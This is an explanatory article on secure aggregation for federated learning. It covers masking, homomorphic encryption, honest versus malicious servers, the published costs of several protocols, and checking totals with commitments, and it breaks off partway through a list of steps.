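# Honest-server assumptions in the cost of secure training, and what a malicious server can do to encrypted inputs

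## What does the server do in secure training, and what is it trusted with?

In secure training, several parties train one machine-learning model on their combined data without showing that data to each other or to whoever runs the training. These parties, called clients, may be hospitals with patient records or phones with text messages. In most designs, a server collects a contribution from every client, adds the contributions up and sends back an improved model. Cryptography keeps the server from reading any single contribution, but it does much less to ensure that the server adds them correctly, or adds them at all. Many published protocols, and the costs published for them, are based on the assumption that it will.

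### One round of federated learning

Most of these designs build on federated learning, in which clients keep their data and the server sends them the model to train. A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, that training gradually adjusts. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) describe a typical round in *DISAGG*. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to a random sample of clients. Each client trains for several steps on its own data and sends back its update $x_i$, the change in its parameters. The server adds up the updates, usually divides by the number of clients, and applies the result to $w_t$ to get $w_{t+1}$, the starting point for the next round.

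In a simpler variant, FedSGD, the client instead sends a gradient, which describes how much the model's error on that client's data would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter. The server then performs the training step itself.

*SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, distinguishes two settings. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are a few dozen institutions with good computers and reliable connections. In the cross-device setting, they are a large, changing group of phones, some of which drop out during a round.

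In both settings the server needs only the total. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) bases its protocol on the observation that a server can train a model without seeing any individual update.

### Why an update can reveal training data

A client computes its update from its data, and an observer can sometimes recover the data from the update. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) studies the simplest case, a network whose first layer is fully connected. Every neuron in such a layer takes a weighted sum of all the input values, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result on if it is positive. For a single training example $x$, the gradient for the neuron's weights is $c \cdot x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, where $c$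 is a number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly, provided the neuron's result was positive.

Clients normally train on batches of examples, and a neuron's gradient then mixes all the examples that activated it. The division returns a clean example only when a single example activated the neuron. Earlier single-round attacks of this kind recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the server fully controlled the model's parameters. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi subtract each recovered example from the mixture, which exposes more of them. Their attacker, who only watched an honestly trained network, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The result applies to clients that send a single gradient.

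However, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined the other main approach, in which an attacker guesses an input and keeps adjusting it until it would produce the observed update. They concluded that this is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-tuned classifiers and object detectors, even when the update comes from one image. All three detectors they tested resisted the attack under normal training, but it worked on one of them, YOLOv8-nano, when the clients trained in a mode meant for using a model rather than training it.

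These findings are compatible because the division trick needs the raw input to enter a fully connected layer, whereas the classifiers that Valadi and colleagues tested, such as ResNet and Swin, take in images through small filters or patches. Valadi and colleagues also left out attackers with a generative model trained on similar data, and servers that tamper with the model. For text, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points to attacks on language models whose gradients may expose sensitive text, and Bonawitz and colleagues had already noted that an update from a phone keyboard can sometimes reveal individual words the user typed.

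This uncertainty has practical effects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the exchanged model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The regulator has since taken a more favorable view of federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks. Secure aggregation instead hides the individual updates from the server, which learns only their sum.

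### Cancelling masks

Bonawitz and colleagues hide each update by adding random numbers that cancel out when the server sums the updates. For example, clients A, B and C hold the private numbers 12, 30 and 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and negative numbers wrap around. Thus 149 becomes 49, and −3 becomes 97. Each private number must be between 0 and 33, so the true total stays below 100 and wrapping doesn't change it.

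Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99. Suppose A and B pick 57, A and C pick 81, and B and C pick 24. Within each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the number and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Private number | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 + 57 + 81 = 150 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 − 57 + 24 = −3 | 97 |
| C | 7 | 7 − 81 − 24 = −98 | 2 |

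The server adds 50, 97 and 2 to get 149, and keeps the last two digits, 49. This equals 12 + 30 + 7 because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The server learns nothing else from the three messages. For example, the private numbers 5, 33 and 11 also add up to 49, and with masks of 25, 20 and 89 they would have produced exactly the same messages. For every set of private numbers with the right total, exactly 100 of the possible mask choices produce 50, 97 and 2, so the messages are not evidence for one set over another.

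A real update is a vector of perhaps millions of decimal fractions, so clients first round the entries to whole numbers within a fixed modulus. Mehmood and colleagues observed negligible harm to the model with a modulus of $2^{32}$ or more. Sending vectors of masks between all pairs of clients would require too much communication, so each pair agrees on a short secret seed and both clients expand it into the same long mask. Phones generally can't connect to each other directly, so the server relays the messages that set up these seeds, in addition to computing the result.

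If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their messages, the server holds 50 and 97, which add up to 47 modulo 100, although A and B's true total is 42. The extra 5 is left over from their masks with C (81 + 24 = 105, or 5 modulo 100). So that the server can remove such leftovers, every client splits the secret behind its masks into shares in advance and gives them to the others, and a large enough group can rebuild the secret of a client that has left. Each client also adds a second mask of its own to protect its input if its message arrives after it has been presumed lost. The server decides which clients count as lost and could lie about it, but a variant with signed messages and an extra round guards against this.

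### Adding up ciphertexts

Clients can instead encrypt their updates with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes the basic sequence. The clients encrypt their updates and send the ciphertexts to the server, which adds them without any key. The clients then decrypt the sum. The server need not learn the total, whereas with masks it learns the total at the end of every round.

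Homomorphic encryption lets the server add ciphertexts without a key, but it also lets anyone who holds a valid ciphertext turn it into a different valid one, a property known as malleability. Encryption for ordinary messages aims to prevent this. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, for example, the clients' messages are protected by authenticated encryption, so the recipient would reject any message the server altered. Homomorphic encryption gives up that protection on purpose, because the server could not add the ciphertexts otherwise. A server that can add three clients' ciphertexts can also add one of them twice, or add a number that no client sent, and the result still decrypts normally.

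The ciphertexts also carry noise. In BFV and CKKS, two widely used schemes, encryption multiplies the message $m$ by a large scaling factor $\Delta$ and adds a small random error $e$, so the key holder who removes the outer layer finds $\Delta m + e$. Adding ciphertexts adds the errors too:

$$(\Delta m_1 + e_1) + (\Delta m_2 + e_2) = \Delta(m_1 + m_2) + (e_1 + e_2)$$

With a scaling factor of 100, the private numbers 12, 30 and 7 might be stored in their ciphertexts as 1203, 2998 and 704, which add up to 4905. BFV, an exact scheme, divides by 100 and rounds to 49. The result is exact as long as the accumulated error is less than half the scaling factor. CKKS, an approximate scheme, skips the rounding and returns something like 49.05, which is close enough for most model updates. The secrecy of the message depends on the error, because someone who learns the error in enough ciphertexts can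 calculate the secret key. Researchers have shown attacks that do this using decrypted results.

In the simplest arrangement, all clients hold the same secret key, so a single client that teams up with the server can expose everyone's updates. Threshold decryption removes this weakness. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes a threshold scheme as one in which several parties hold shares of the secret key and jointly carry out an operation such as decryption. In the multiparty scheme that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues take as their starting point, every client holds a share and all of them must take part in decryption, so one absent client blocks it for everyone. A server that teams up with some of the clients cannot decrypt anyone else's ciphertext without the remaining clients' help. It can still subtract those clients' updates from the decrypted sum, and if every client but one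 has joined it, it can read the last client's update.

### Splitting updates among several servers

Secret sharing needs more than one server but no keys to protect the values themselves. Each client splits its number into random pieces that add up to the original and gives each server one piece. With two servers and the same modulus of 100, A might split 12 into 85 and 27, B might split 30 into 44 and 86, and C might split 7 into 61 and 46. One server adds 85, 44 and 61 and gets 90. The other adds 27, 86 and 46 and gets 59. The two subtotals add up to 149, which is again 49 modulo 100, and each server has seen only random-looking numbers.

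Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) state in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, an Internet draft that specifies such systems, that privacy requires at least one honest server. The pieces of an input reveal nothing about it until someone holds all of them and can reconstruct it. Privacy therefore depends on non-collusion, the assumption that the servers do not pool what they see. Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed HDMM*, doubt that this is easy to arrange, because a deployed system usually collects data for one organisation, which must find a second one that verifiably does not work with it. DISAGG avoids outside organisations by giving the pieces to a small committee of clients, who add them.

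### Semi-honest servers, malicious servers and an imagined trusted party

What these methods achieve depends on how the server behaves. A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the clients' data from what it sees. A malicious server may do anything, including sending false messages, leaving messages out, changing its inputs or reporting an invented result. Either kind may also collude with some of the clients. Recent work still often assumes a semi-honest server. Mehmood and colleagues prove privacy against such a server, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues assume that both the server and the clients follow the protocol.

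Protocol designers who drop that assumption list specific attacks. In *NFSA* (2026), a single-server design, the server may forge users' inputs to deceive the parties that help with decryption, or return an incorrect sum. In the two-server design of *TAPAS* (2026), one malicious server can target the honest clients' inputs and misreport the total, while the other can pass on inconsistent data that spoils the result.

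Cryptographers define what a protocol guarantees by comparing it with an imagined trusted party, called the ideal functionality. In the version Sedimo and colleagues give for secure aggregation, every client sends its vector $x_i$ to the trusted party, which gives the server $\sum_i x_i$. A security proof shows that an attacker in the real protocol learns only what it could have learned in this imagined setting.

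The usual way to prove this is to describe a simulator, a procedure that receives only what the trusted party would hand over and produces messages that look just like real ones. In the masking example, the simulator receives the total 49, picks two numbers between 0 and 99 at random, and chooses a third so that all three add up to 49 modulo 100. These numbers have exactly the same distribution as the messages of A, B and C. Since anyone who knows the total could generate such messages, the real ones cannot reveal more than the total. Bonawitz and colleagues prove the security of their full protocol in a similar way, with extra steps for seeds and dropouts.

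The wording of the ideal functionality matters as much as the proof. In the two-line version, the trusted party gives the sum to the server and stops, so even a flawless proof does not cover what the server later tells the clients.

### Privacy, correctness and availability

Clients therefore rely on the server not to learn their inputs, to compute the right result, and to keep the service running.

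The privacy goal, which Mansouri and colleagues call aggregator obliviousness, is that the server learns no more than the sum reveals. The sum can reveal a good deal. The survey describes a case late in training, when updates hardly change from one round to the next. If one client sits out a round, the difference between two successive sums is close to that client's update. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, so designers often combine it with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the contributions.

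Correctness, which the survey calls aggregate integrity, is a separate goal from privacy. It means that a malicious server cannot pass off a false sum without the clients noticing. Masking can protect privacy without ensuring correctness. Suppose the server receives 50, 97 and 2, correctly computes 49, and then announces 60. Client A knows that its own number is 12 and that B and C each hold something between 0 and 33, so any total from 12 to 78 looks possible to A. B and C would also accept 60, so no client can tell that the total is false. The privacy guarantee still holds in full, because the server has learned only the true total. Ordinary federated learning with a server that follows the rules produces the correct average but lets the server see every update.

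Published guarantees often cover the privacy of inputs but not the correctness of the result. Bonawitz and colleagues state that they show only the privacy of honest users' inputs against parties who break the rules, and that correctness and availability are much harder to add when some users misbehave. Sedimo and colleagues explain that single-server protocols typically don't guarantee correctness because the server is the only source of the final result, so a corrupted server can output anything.

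Several servers can check each other's work. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold overlapping shares, so each share is stored on two servers. A malicious server can add an error to its shares, but another server rebuilds the result from a copy that the malicious server does not control. The servers then compare short fingerprints of their results and stop the protocol if any differ. This is security with abort, which means that cheating causes a halt and never a wrong result or a leak. It protects correctness but not availability, because a malicious server can trigger the halt every time. Clients have even less recourse with a single server, because cryptography cannot force it to respond.

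Sedimo and colleagues defend the weaker guarantee by arguing that a company gathering statistics about its customers wants the right answer for its own business and has little reason to falsify it, while the customers mainly want protection from the company. This argument is reasonable for statistics that stay with the company, but it fits federated learning less well. Hospitals that train a shared model want the result for themselves, so a server with a motive to spoil or bias it could harm them directly. The server also sends the resulting model back to the clients, who use it to compute their next updates. Mansouri and colleagues cite work by Pasquini and colleagues in which a malicious server exploits this by sending out specially chosen models so that the protected sum contains only one targeted client's update.

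## What do published cost figures measure, and what does an honest-server assumption leave out?

A published cost figure normally describes a run in which every party follows the protocol. An accurate figure can still be too low for clients who cannot trust the server, because the protocol that the researchers timed has no steps for checking the server's behavior.

### What goes into a cost figure

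A cost model lists the rounds of messages, traffic, computing time and hardware that a protocol needs. A useful one also separates one-off setup from recurring work and shows what each party must provide.

Mehmood and colleagues break down costs this way in their comparison of DISAGG, in which a committee of clients adds the updates, with OPA, a protocol by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou. In OPA, each client sends the server one masked update per round, and a committee helps the server remove the combined mask. The table gives times in seconds for one training round with 100,000 clients and a model of 100,000 parameters.

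| Part of the round | OPA | DISAGG |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 50.98 | 14.00 |
| Communication, average client | 6.93 | 13.64 |
| Communication, average committee member | 1.15 | 3.74 |
| Computing, average client | 27.84 | 6.21 |
| Computing, average committee member | 0.17 | 18.83 |
| Computing, server | 211.19 | 8.89 |
| Total | 298.30 | 65.33 |

DISAGG comes out 4.56 times as fast as OPA. Most of the gain is on the server, while committee members compute for longer, almost 19 seconds instead of less than one. The communication rows are estimates, because Mehmood and colleagues counted the data and converted it into seconds using assumed connection speeds. Totals in seconds can also hide how much data a phone must download. With a million clients and a million parameters, DISAGG's fastest setting would make each committee member download more than 12 GB per round, compared with about 32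 MB in OPA. Another setting cuts this to about 269 MB and should still be at least three times as fast as OPA.

Every row in the table lists work that a party does while following the protocol. The table has no row for checking the server, because the protocol assumes that the server follows the rules.

The assumption also affects numbers that seem unrelated to it, such as the size of the committee. DISAGG keeps updates private as long as fewer than a threshold number of committee members collude with the server. Mehmood and colleagues choose the size so that a committee drawn at random from all clients has less than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including that many colluders. But the server makes the draw, so a malicious server could fill the committee with its accomplices, and the calculation would no longer apply. To guard against this, the parties would need an additional service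 to supply randomness that they all trust.

### The missing checks and the expected loss

The published figure leaves out the price of the missing checks and the loss to expect if the server deviates. A fuller account would be

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{run}} + C_{\text{checks}} + p \cdot L$$

where $C_{\text{run}}$ is the published cost, $C_{\text{checks}}$ is the cost of checking the server, $p$ is the probability that the server deviates and gets away with it, and $L$ is the damage if it does. Checks add to the cost but lower $p$. Assuming an honest server sets both $C_{\text{checks}}$ and $p$ to zero.

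Suppose a training run costs €10,000, checks that stop every deviation would add another €10,000, and a successful deviation would cause €5 million of damage. The checks are worth buying if the chance of such a deviation without them is above 0.2%. Engineers can measure the cost of running and checking a protocol, but estimating the chance of a deviation is mostly a judgment about people and institutions, and the damage depends on whose data is at stake.

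*NFSA* describes a secure aggregation design in which clients mask their updates and a few helpers, called decryptors, supply what the server needs to remove the total mask. The design assumes that all parties are semi-honest, but the paper also gives some estimates of the overhead of checks against a malicious server. Signature information inside the masks would stop the server from forging clients' inputs, but each client would have to share one more secret, and the decryptors and the server would have to perform one more reconstruction. Commitments, which are short values that fix a secret number without revealing it, would let clients detect a false total. In an existing scheme called OPSA, they add an overhead of about two to three times.

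Stronger guarantees can also require more helpers. Suppose a protocol has five helpers, called decryptors, and any three of them can complete a decryption. If all five follow the rules, two can drop out, and inputs stay private even if two others share what they know with the server. The maliciously secure version of OPA must also cope with decryptors that return false values, and it requires that dropouts and corrupted decryptors together make up less than a third of the total. Tolerating two of each would take at least 13 decryptors instead of five.

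Some methods that make a semi-honest protocol fast are hard to combine with checks. NFSA packs several numbers into one using the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 17 can stand for the pair (2, 3), because it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Similarly, 16 stands for (1, 2). Their sum, 33, stands for (3, 5), which is the sum of the two pairs. The client then masks one number instead of two. Packing four numbers at a time cut the masking time for about 262,000 numbers from 7.56 to 2.03 seconds. But a packed number mixes its parts, so a client can't easily prove that each part lies within a permitted range. Such a proof would help defend against clients that send extremely large updates. A fully checked version of NFSA might lose some of its speed.

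### Comparisons between unequal protocols

The 7.56 seconds in that comparison are for OPA, which is best known for a version that withstands malicious parties. *NFSA* compares its masking with OPA's semi-honest version, without any verification, so the comparison is fair. But a reader who knows OPA as a maliciously secure protocol could think NFSA gives the same protection for about a quarter of the computing time. Readers could make the same mistake about a larger reduction, the fall in each decryptor's traffic from 19.25 to 0.19 MB in a test with 100 clients. *NFSA* itself describes OPA as the more robust choice where full malicious security is needed.

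The name OPA covers both versions, so a ratio such as DISAGG's 4.56 is clear only if the reader knows which version it refers to. The OPA costs that Mehmood and colleagues describe come from preparing, applying and removing masks, steps that the semi-honest version also needs.

Comparisons can also time different steps for different methods. *CryptoTrain* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported training on encrypted data 5.3 times as fast as an earlier method. In its system, a client encrypts its data and the model and hands the multiplications to a single semi-honest server. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes about seven times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. The client and server therefore multiply encrypted random numbers in advance and later use the results to replace the slow multiplications with faster ones.

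For a small image classifier, the 5.3-fold speedup compares 15.72 hours of training with 83.7 hours for the earlier method, but the 15.72 hours exclude the advance work. With that work included, training takes 41.69 hours. This is about twice as fast as the earlier method, but slower than the 32.12 hours taken by the simpler version that Xue and colleagues used as their own baseline. On a larger network, the full system takes 1,704 hours and the baseline takes 4,351, so the full system is 2.6 times as fast when the advance work is counted, compared with 8.2 times when it is not.

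The two methods in the 5.3 comparison also make different trust assumptions. The earlier method requires at least two servers that do not collude, whereas CryptoTrain requires one server that follows the protocol. CryptoTrain's client decrypts the server's results layer by layer, but the protocol has no step for checking them, so a wrong result would carry into the rest of the training.

### How HE-OFT works

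*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) gives detailed costs for a protocol and states that its server must be honest. The protocol lets several organizations jointly fine-tune a large public model, that is, train it further on their own data. No party holds the fine-tuned model unencrypted, because a model trained on medical or financial records may itself be confidential.

Each client leaves the public model unchanged and trains two small additions. One is an adapter, which adjusts the model's inner workings and never leaves the client. The other is a classifier head, the last step of the model, which turns 768 numbers describing an input (its features) into one score for each possible class. The client encrypts the change in its head and uploads it once. The server then computes an encrypted shared head in which clients with more examples of a class have more influence on that class:

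$$\theta^*_c = \theta_{0,c} + \frac{\sum_j n_{j,c}\,\Delta_{j,c}}{\sum_j n_{j,c}}$$

Here $\theta_{0,c}$ is the public starting point for class $c$, $\Delta_{j,c}$ is client $j$'s change to it, and $n_{j,c}$ is the number of examples of that class the client holds. If one hospital has 90 examples of a disease and another has 10, and a parameter rose by 2 at the first and fell by 1 at the second, the shared parameter rises by (90 × 2 − 10 × 1) / 100 = 1.7. The server also does the division under encryption, because if the clients could see the class totals, all but one of them could pool their counts and work out the last client's.

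The clients then test, also under encryption, whether the shared head works better with their adapters or with the plain public model. They decrypt only the outcome of that choice.

To classify a new input, a client computes its features, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server applies the encrypted head to get encrypted scores, then finds the highest one through a series of encrypted comparisons. A quorum, meaning a group of clients large enough to decrypt, converts the resulting label so that only the client that asked can read it. In the measured version, the quorum is all clients. In tests on five classification tasks, accuracy was 61–79%, compared with 20–48% for a client training alone.

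### What HE-OFT costs

With ten clients, each client sends 344 MiB once during setup and 12 to 44 MiB for training. Each query then uses 13.5 MiB of traffic: 7.5 MiB for the encrypted features, 5 MiB for the quorum's contributions and 1 MiB for the encrypted label. On a single processor core, a query takes from 443.1 seconds with four classes to 1,713.1 seconds with a hundred. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor would reduce this to between 56.1 and 255.1 seconds.

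Almost all of that time goes into finding the highest score without decrypting anything. If the client received the scores instead of just the label, a four-class query would take 2.6 seconds, so hiding the scores makes a query about 170 times slower. But a client could calculate the whole head exactly from 769 sets of scores, while building a copy that agrees with it 90% of the time takes 12,000 to 200,000 labels. Since the system is otherwise the same, the comparison directly measures how much time one guarantee adds, and such measurements are rare for guarantees about the server.

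The 344 MiB figure excludes 8.70 GiB of special keys that the clients generate together before the first query. The server needs these keys for bootstrapping, an operation that restores a ciphertext's capacity for further computation after multiplications have used it up. The clients could instead help restore the capacity each time, which makes the comparisons about 13 times faster but adds roughly 1.6 GiB of traffic to every query with a hundred classes. By about the sixth such query, the added traffic exceeds the size of the keys.

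Choosing between the two ways of using the head also happens only once. It took 400 seconds and 3.4 GiB for five clients and four classes, and 7,111 seconds and 145.4 GiB for twenty clients and a hundred classes. Kanpak and colleagues measured this step with the clients helping to restore capacity, so the version they recommend would use less traffic but take longer.

### Why clients cannot recognize a wrong ciphertext

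All these costs are for an honest server. A malicious one could ask the quorum to help decrypt something other than a label, such as part of the shared head. Kanpak and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that clients can't prevent this by judging what the ciphertext contains.

Let $D$ be any efficient rule that a client uses to decide whether to help, with $D = 1$ meaning yes. The rule may use the ciphertext and anything else the client knows, as long as that other knowledge is independent of the hidden message. For any two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$,

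$$|\Pr[D(\mathrm{Enc}(m_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(\mathrm{Enc}(m_1)) = 1]| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

The right-hand side becomes negligible as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows, so the client helps with both ciphertexts almost equally often.

Suppose a rule approved encrypted labels noticeably more often than encrypted pieces of the head. Anyone could then use that rule to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart. Secure encryption prevents this for anyone with too few key shares to decrypt, and a single client has only one share, so no such rule exists. An honest client must help decrypt genuine labels for the system to work, so it will help decrypt pieces of the head just as often.

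Kanpak and colleagues conclude that no protocol in which clients decrypt ciphertexts presented by the server can be secure against a malicious server, which is more than the proposition shows. Clients can't judge a ciphertext by its content, but they may be able to check where it came from. A client that has the encrypted head and the encrypted features can repeat the server's computation and see whether it gets the same ciphertext, without learning what is inside. The proposition does not apply to this client, because the encrypted inputs determine the hidden message even though the client can't read them. Both remedies that Kanpak and colleagues propose have clients decrypt what the server presents, after checking its origin or a proof.

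The proposition also leaves open how much damage a deviation would do. The quorum converts each answer into a form that only the requesting client can read, so the server would need to collude with at least one client. Together they could obtain the entire four-class head with one request, so any limit on the number of queries would be pointless.

This would be a serious loss for a company that considers the model a trade secret, but it may matter less to the people in the training data. When Kanpak and colleagues gave an attacker the unencrypted heads for three text tasks, the attacker did little better than chance at telling who was in the training data. However, the server could instead present other ciphertexts, such as a client's encrypted features, from which someone could approximately reconstruct the client's input. Wrong ciphertexts can also help an attacker recover secret keys.

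### The price of checking HE-OFT's server

The first remedy Kanpak and colleagues propose is for quorum members to recompute every query. This works because the server's computation has no random steps, so an honest repetition gives the same ciphertext, bit for bit. Members would have to check them all, since a single unchecked query could leak the head.

The following estimate applies simple arithmetic to measurements by Kanpak and colleagues, who did not make the estimate themselves. It assumes ten clients, each of which takes part in every decryption and recomputes every query on hardware like the server's.

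| Cost | As published | With recomputation by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic per query | 13.5 MiB | about 81 MiB |
| Total computing per query, 4 classes | 443 s | about 4,900 s |
| Total computing per query, 100 classes | 1,713 s | about 18,800 s |
| Extra keys for each client to download once | none | about 8.7 GiB or more |

Traffic rises because nine other clients each need the 7.5 MiB of encrypted features, and computation rises elevenfold because eleven parties do the same work. The requesting client need not wait much longer if everyone starts at the same time. If the members wait for the server's result before they begin, the delay roughly doubles, to between 15 minutes and almost an hour. The estimate leaves out smaller items, such as copies of the encrypted head and of the ciphertext the members must compare.

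This would also defeat much of the purpose of having a server, because a client that has recomputed a query already has the correct encrypted label and doesn't need the server's copy. Recomputation assumes the encrypted head is correct, so every query would still pass if the server had combined the uploads wrongly. The members would have to check that step separately. Clients also lose privacy because the quorum learns which client asked each question, although in HE-OFT it learns this anyway when it converts the label.

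The second remedy is for the server to prove that it computed correctly, using a zero-knowledge proof or a form of homomorphic encryption with built-in verification. Clients would then need neither the head nor the features, but producing such proofs for encrypted computation adds considerable overhead.

### A gap between the measurements and the security proof

HE-OFT's published costs are incomplete even if the server is honest. When clients decrypt a ciphertext together, each adds random noise to its contribution so that the others learn only the result. The security proof requires this noise to be much larger than the error already in the ciphertext. The scheme that HE-OFT builds on requires a factor of $2^{\lambda/2}$, or $2^{64}$ at the common security level of $\lambda = 128$.

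Kanpak and colleagues measured a version that adds noise only eight times as large as the error in a newly encrypted message, a value the software library uses in its own tests. By the end of a query, the error in the ciphertext is several orders of magnitude larger than that noise. They acknowledge that the proof therefore doesn't cover the version behind the cost figures. They don't know whether an attacker could exploit the exposed error, but they describe how repeated queries could lead to key recovery.

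Adding more noise without changing the scaling factor would make the answers unreadable. HE-OFT stores values with a scaling factor of $2^{45}$, and the error at the end of a query is about $2^{13}$ with four classes and $2^{17}$ with a hundred. Noise $2^{64}$ times larger than that error would be about $2^{77}$ to $2^{81}$. To keep the answer readable, the scaling factor would have to grow by more than 30 bits, and the numbers in each ciphertext would grow with it.

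Kanpak and colleagues write that this would change every cost they report, but they did not measure by how much. Their other results give a rough idea of the size of the change. Larger numbers generally require longer ciphertexts for the same level of security, and each doubling in length roughly doubles the basic arithmetic and the traffic. One doubling would raise the traffic per query from 13.5 to 27 MiB.

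As a compromise, they recommend noise of $2^{25}$, which makes key recovery much harder without adding time or traffic. All 150 decryptions they tested with this setting gave the right label, but the noise is still far smaller than the proof requires.

The guarantee against malicious clients is also incomplete. It assumes that clients commit to their key shares before revealing them and that their messages are well formed. Zero-knowledge proofs could ensure that the messages are well formed, but HE-OFT does not include them, so their cost is missing from the figures too.

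### The case for assuming an honest server

Despite these gaps, it is reasonable to design for a semi-honest server. Much of the risk to private data involves no deviation from the protocol. An employee may look through stored files, a thief may steal a backup, or a court may order the operator to hand over its records. Protection against a semi-honest server covers all these cases, as long as the server stores only protected data. Deviating from the protocol, by contrast, requires someone to change the software on purpose, which colleagues might notice and logs might record.

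The honest-server assumption is most plausible when the clients are a few institutions that know who runs the server. Ten hospitals that hire a university computing center can put its duties in a contract, demand audits and sue if it breaks the rules. The center also has a reputation to protect. Even if the hospitals trust the center and each other to run software properly, data protection law may prevent them from pooling their records. The assumption is less plausible for a service with millions of phone users, who have little say over the server and no practical way to inspect it.

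Checks can also be so expensive that participants choose not to train together. If the hospitals had to pay for eleven times as much computing, they might decide to train separately, and clients that trained alone in the HE-OFT tests got much worse results. A protocol that protects against the most likely threats may therefore be better than a stronger one that participants can't afford.

However, contracts and reputation deter cheating only if there is a real chance of discovering it. HE-OFT's clients can't tell a wrong ciphertext from a right one by looking at it, so they might never discover a breach. A form of recomputation that takes less computing could help. The clients could record what the server presented and have one auditor later recompute a random 5% of queries. This would take 22 to 86 seconds of computing per query on average, and would catch a single false request one time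 in twenty. That might deter a computing center that would lose its contract and reputation. The audit would not undo a leak that had already happened, and neither the audit nor the contract would deter an intruder who had taken over the server.

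## Can a server change a sum it cannot read, and can clients detect it?

A server can change a protected total even if it can't read any individual contribution and, in some designs, even if it can't read the total. Clients can detect such changes by publishing short values that the announced total must match. These checks take from about a second to more than half an hour per round, and the fastest detects only some kinds of tampering.

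### Ways to change the total

Suppose clients A, B and C again hold the private numbers 12, 30 and 7, each between 0 and 33. They encrypt the numbers with homomorphic encryption, and the server should return an encryption of the sum, 49. The server can't decrypt anything, but it decides which ciphertexts to add. In the previous round, C's number was 3.

| What the server does | What the clients decrypt |
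|---|---|
| Adds the three ciphertexts | 49 |
| Also adds an encrypted 11 of its own | 60 |
| Leaves out C | 42 |
| Counts A twice | 61 |
| Uses C's ciphertext from the previous round | 45 |
| Discards everything and encrypts 70 | 70 |

Every result in the table looks possible to all three clients, as the false total of 60 did in the masking example, so none of them can tell which is correct.

Masks limit what the server can do with single messages. If it counts A's masked message twice, A's masks no longer cancel and the total comes out as 99 instead of 61. Reusing an old message would also spoil the total, because its masks would be wrong. But once the masks have cancelled, only the server knows the true total, and it can announce any number. It can also leave out C by claiming that C has disconnected, because A and B will then help it remove C's masks.

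Some servers also exclude suspicious updates to protect the model from malicious clients. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) point out in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that such a server could falsify the scores it uses to decide which updates to exclude.

Secure aggregation does not prevent any of this, because it limits only what the server learns, and the server is still the only source of the result.

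### Effects on the model and reasons to cheat

A real update has many entries, and the server can change each by a different amount, so it can move the model to any parameters it chooses. The clients will then start the next round of training from those parameters.

Leaving out a client does less damage but is harder to notice. If C is the only hospital that treats many children, a model trained without its updates will learn little about children. C may find that the model works badly for its patients, but it can't easily tell whether the server ignored its updates or the task is hard.

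Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) suggest in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* that a hired server with no stake in the finished model might skip updates to save computing, or sabotage them to favor one institution over its rivals. Saving computing is a weak motive when the server only adds numbers. In the e-SeaFL protocol (Behnia, Chow and colleagues, *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning*), the server needed 71 milliseconds to combine updates of 16,000 parameters from 200 clients, so skipping a tenth of the updates would save about 7 milliseconds. The motive is stronger when the server does heavy work on ciphertexts, such as answering HE-OFT's queries. Favoritism is a plausible motive in either case if the clients compete.

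### Checking a total with commitments

The usual check relies on the fact that multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Each client could publish the remainder when $2^x$ is divided by 101 as a fingerprint of its private number $x$.

- A publishes 56, the remainder of $2^{12}$.
- B publishes 17, the remainder of $2^{30}$.
- C publishes 27, the remainder of $2^7$.

Anyone can multiply the three fingerprints to get 25,704, which leaves a remainder of 50. The correct total, 49, passes the check because $2^{12} \times 2^{30} \times 2^7 = 2^{49}$, which also leaves 50. If the server announces 60, the check fails because $2^{60}$ leaves 87.

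These fingerprints reveal too much, however. A's number is between 0 and 33, so anyone can calculate all 34 possible fingerprints and see that only 12 gives 56. A commitment prevents this by including a random blinding number $r_i$:

$$c_i = g^{x_i} h^{r_i}$$

Everyone uses the same public numbers $g$ and $h$. If $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, and we again keep only remainders after division by 101, the commitments might be as follows.

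| Client | Private number | Blinding number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 74 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 52 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 22 |

A's commitment no longer reveals A's number, because every other possible number has a blinding number that would also give 74. For example, 30 would give 74 with a blinding number of 83.

The check then has three steps:

1. Every client publishes its commitment before the server announces a result.
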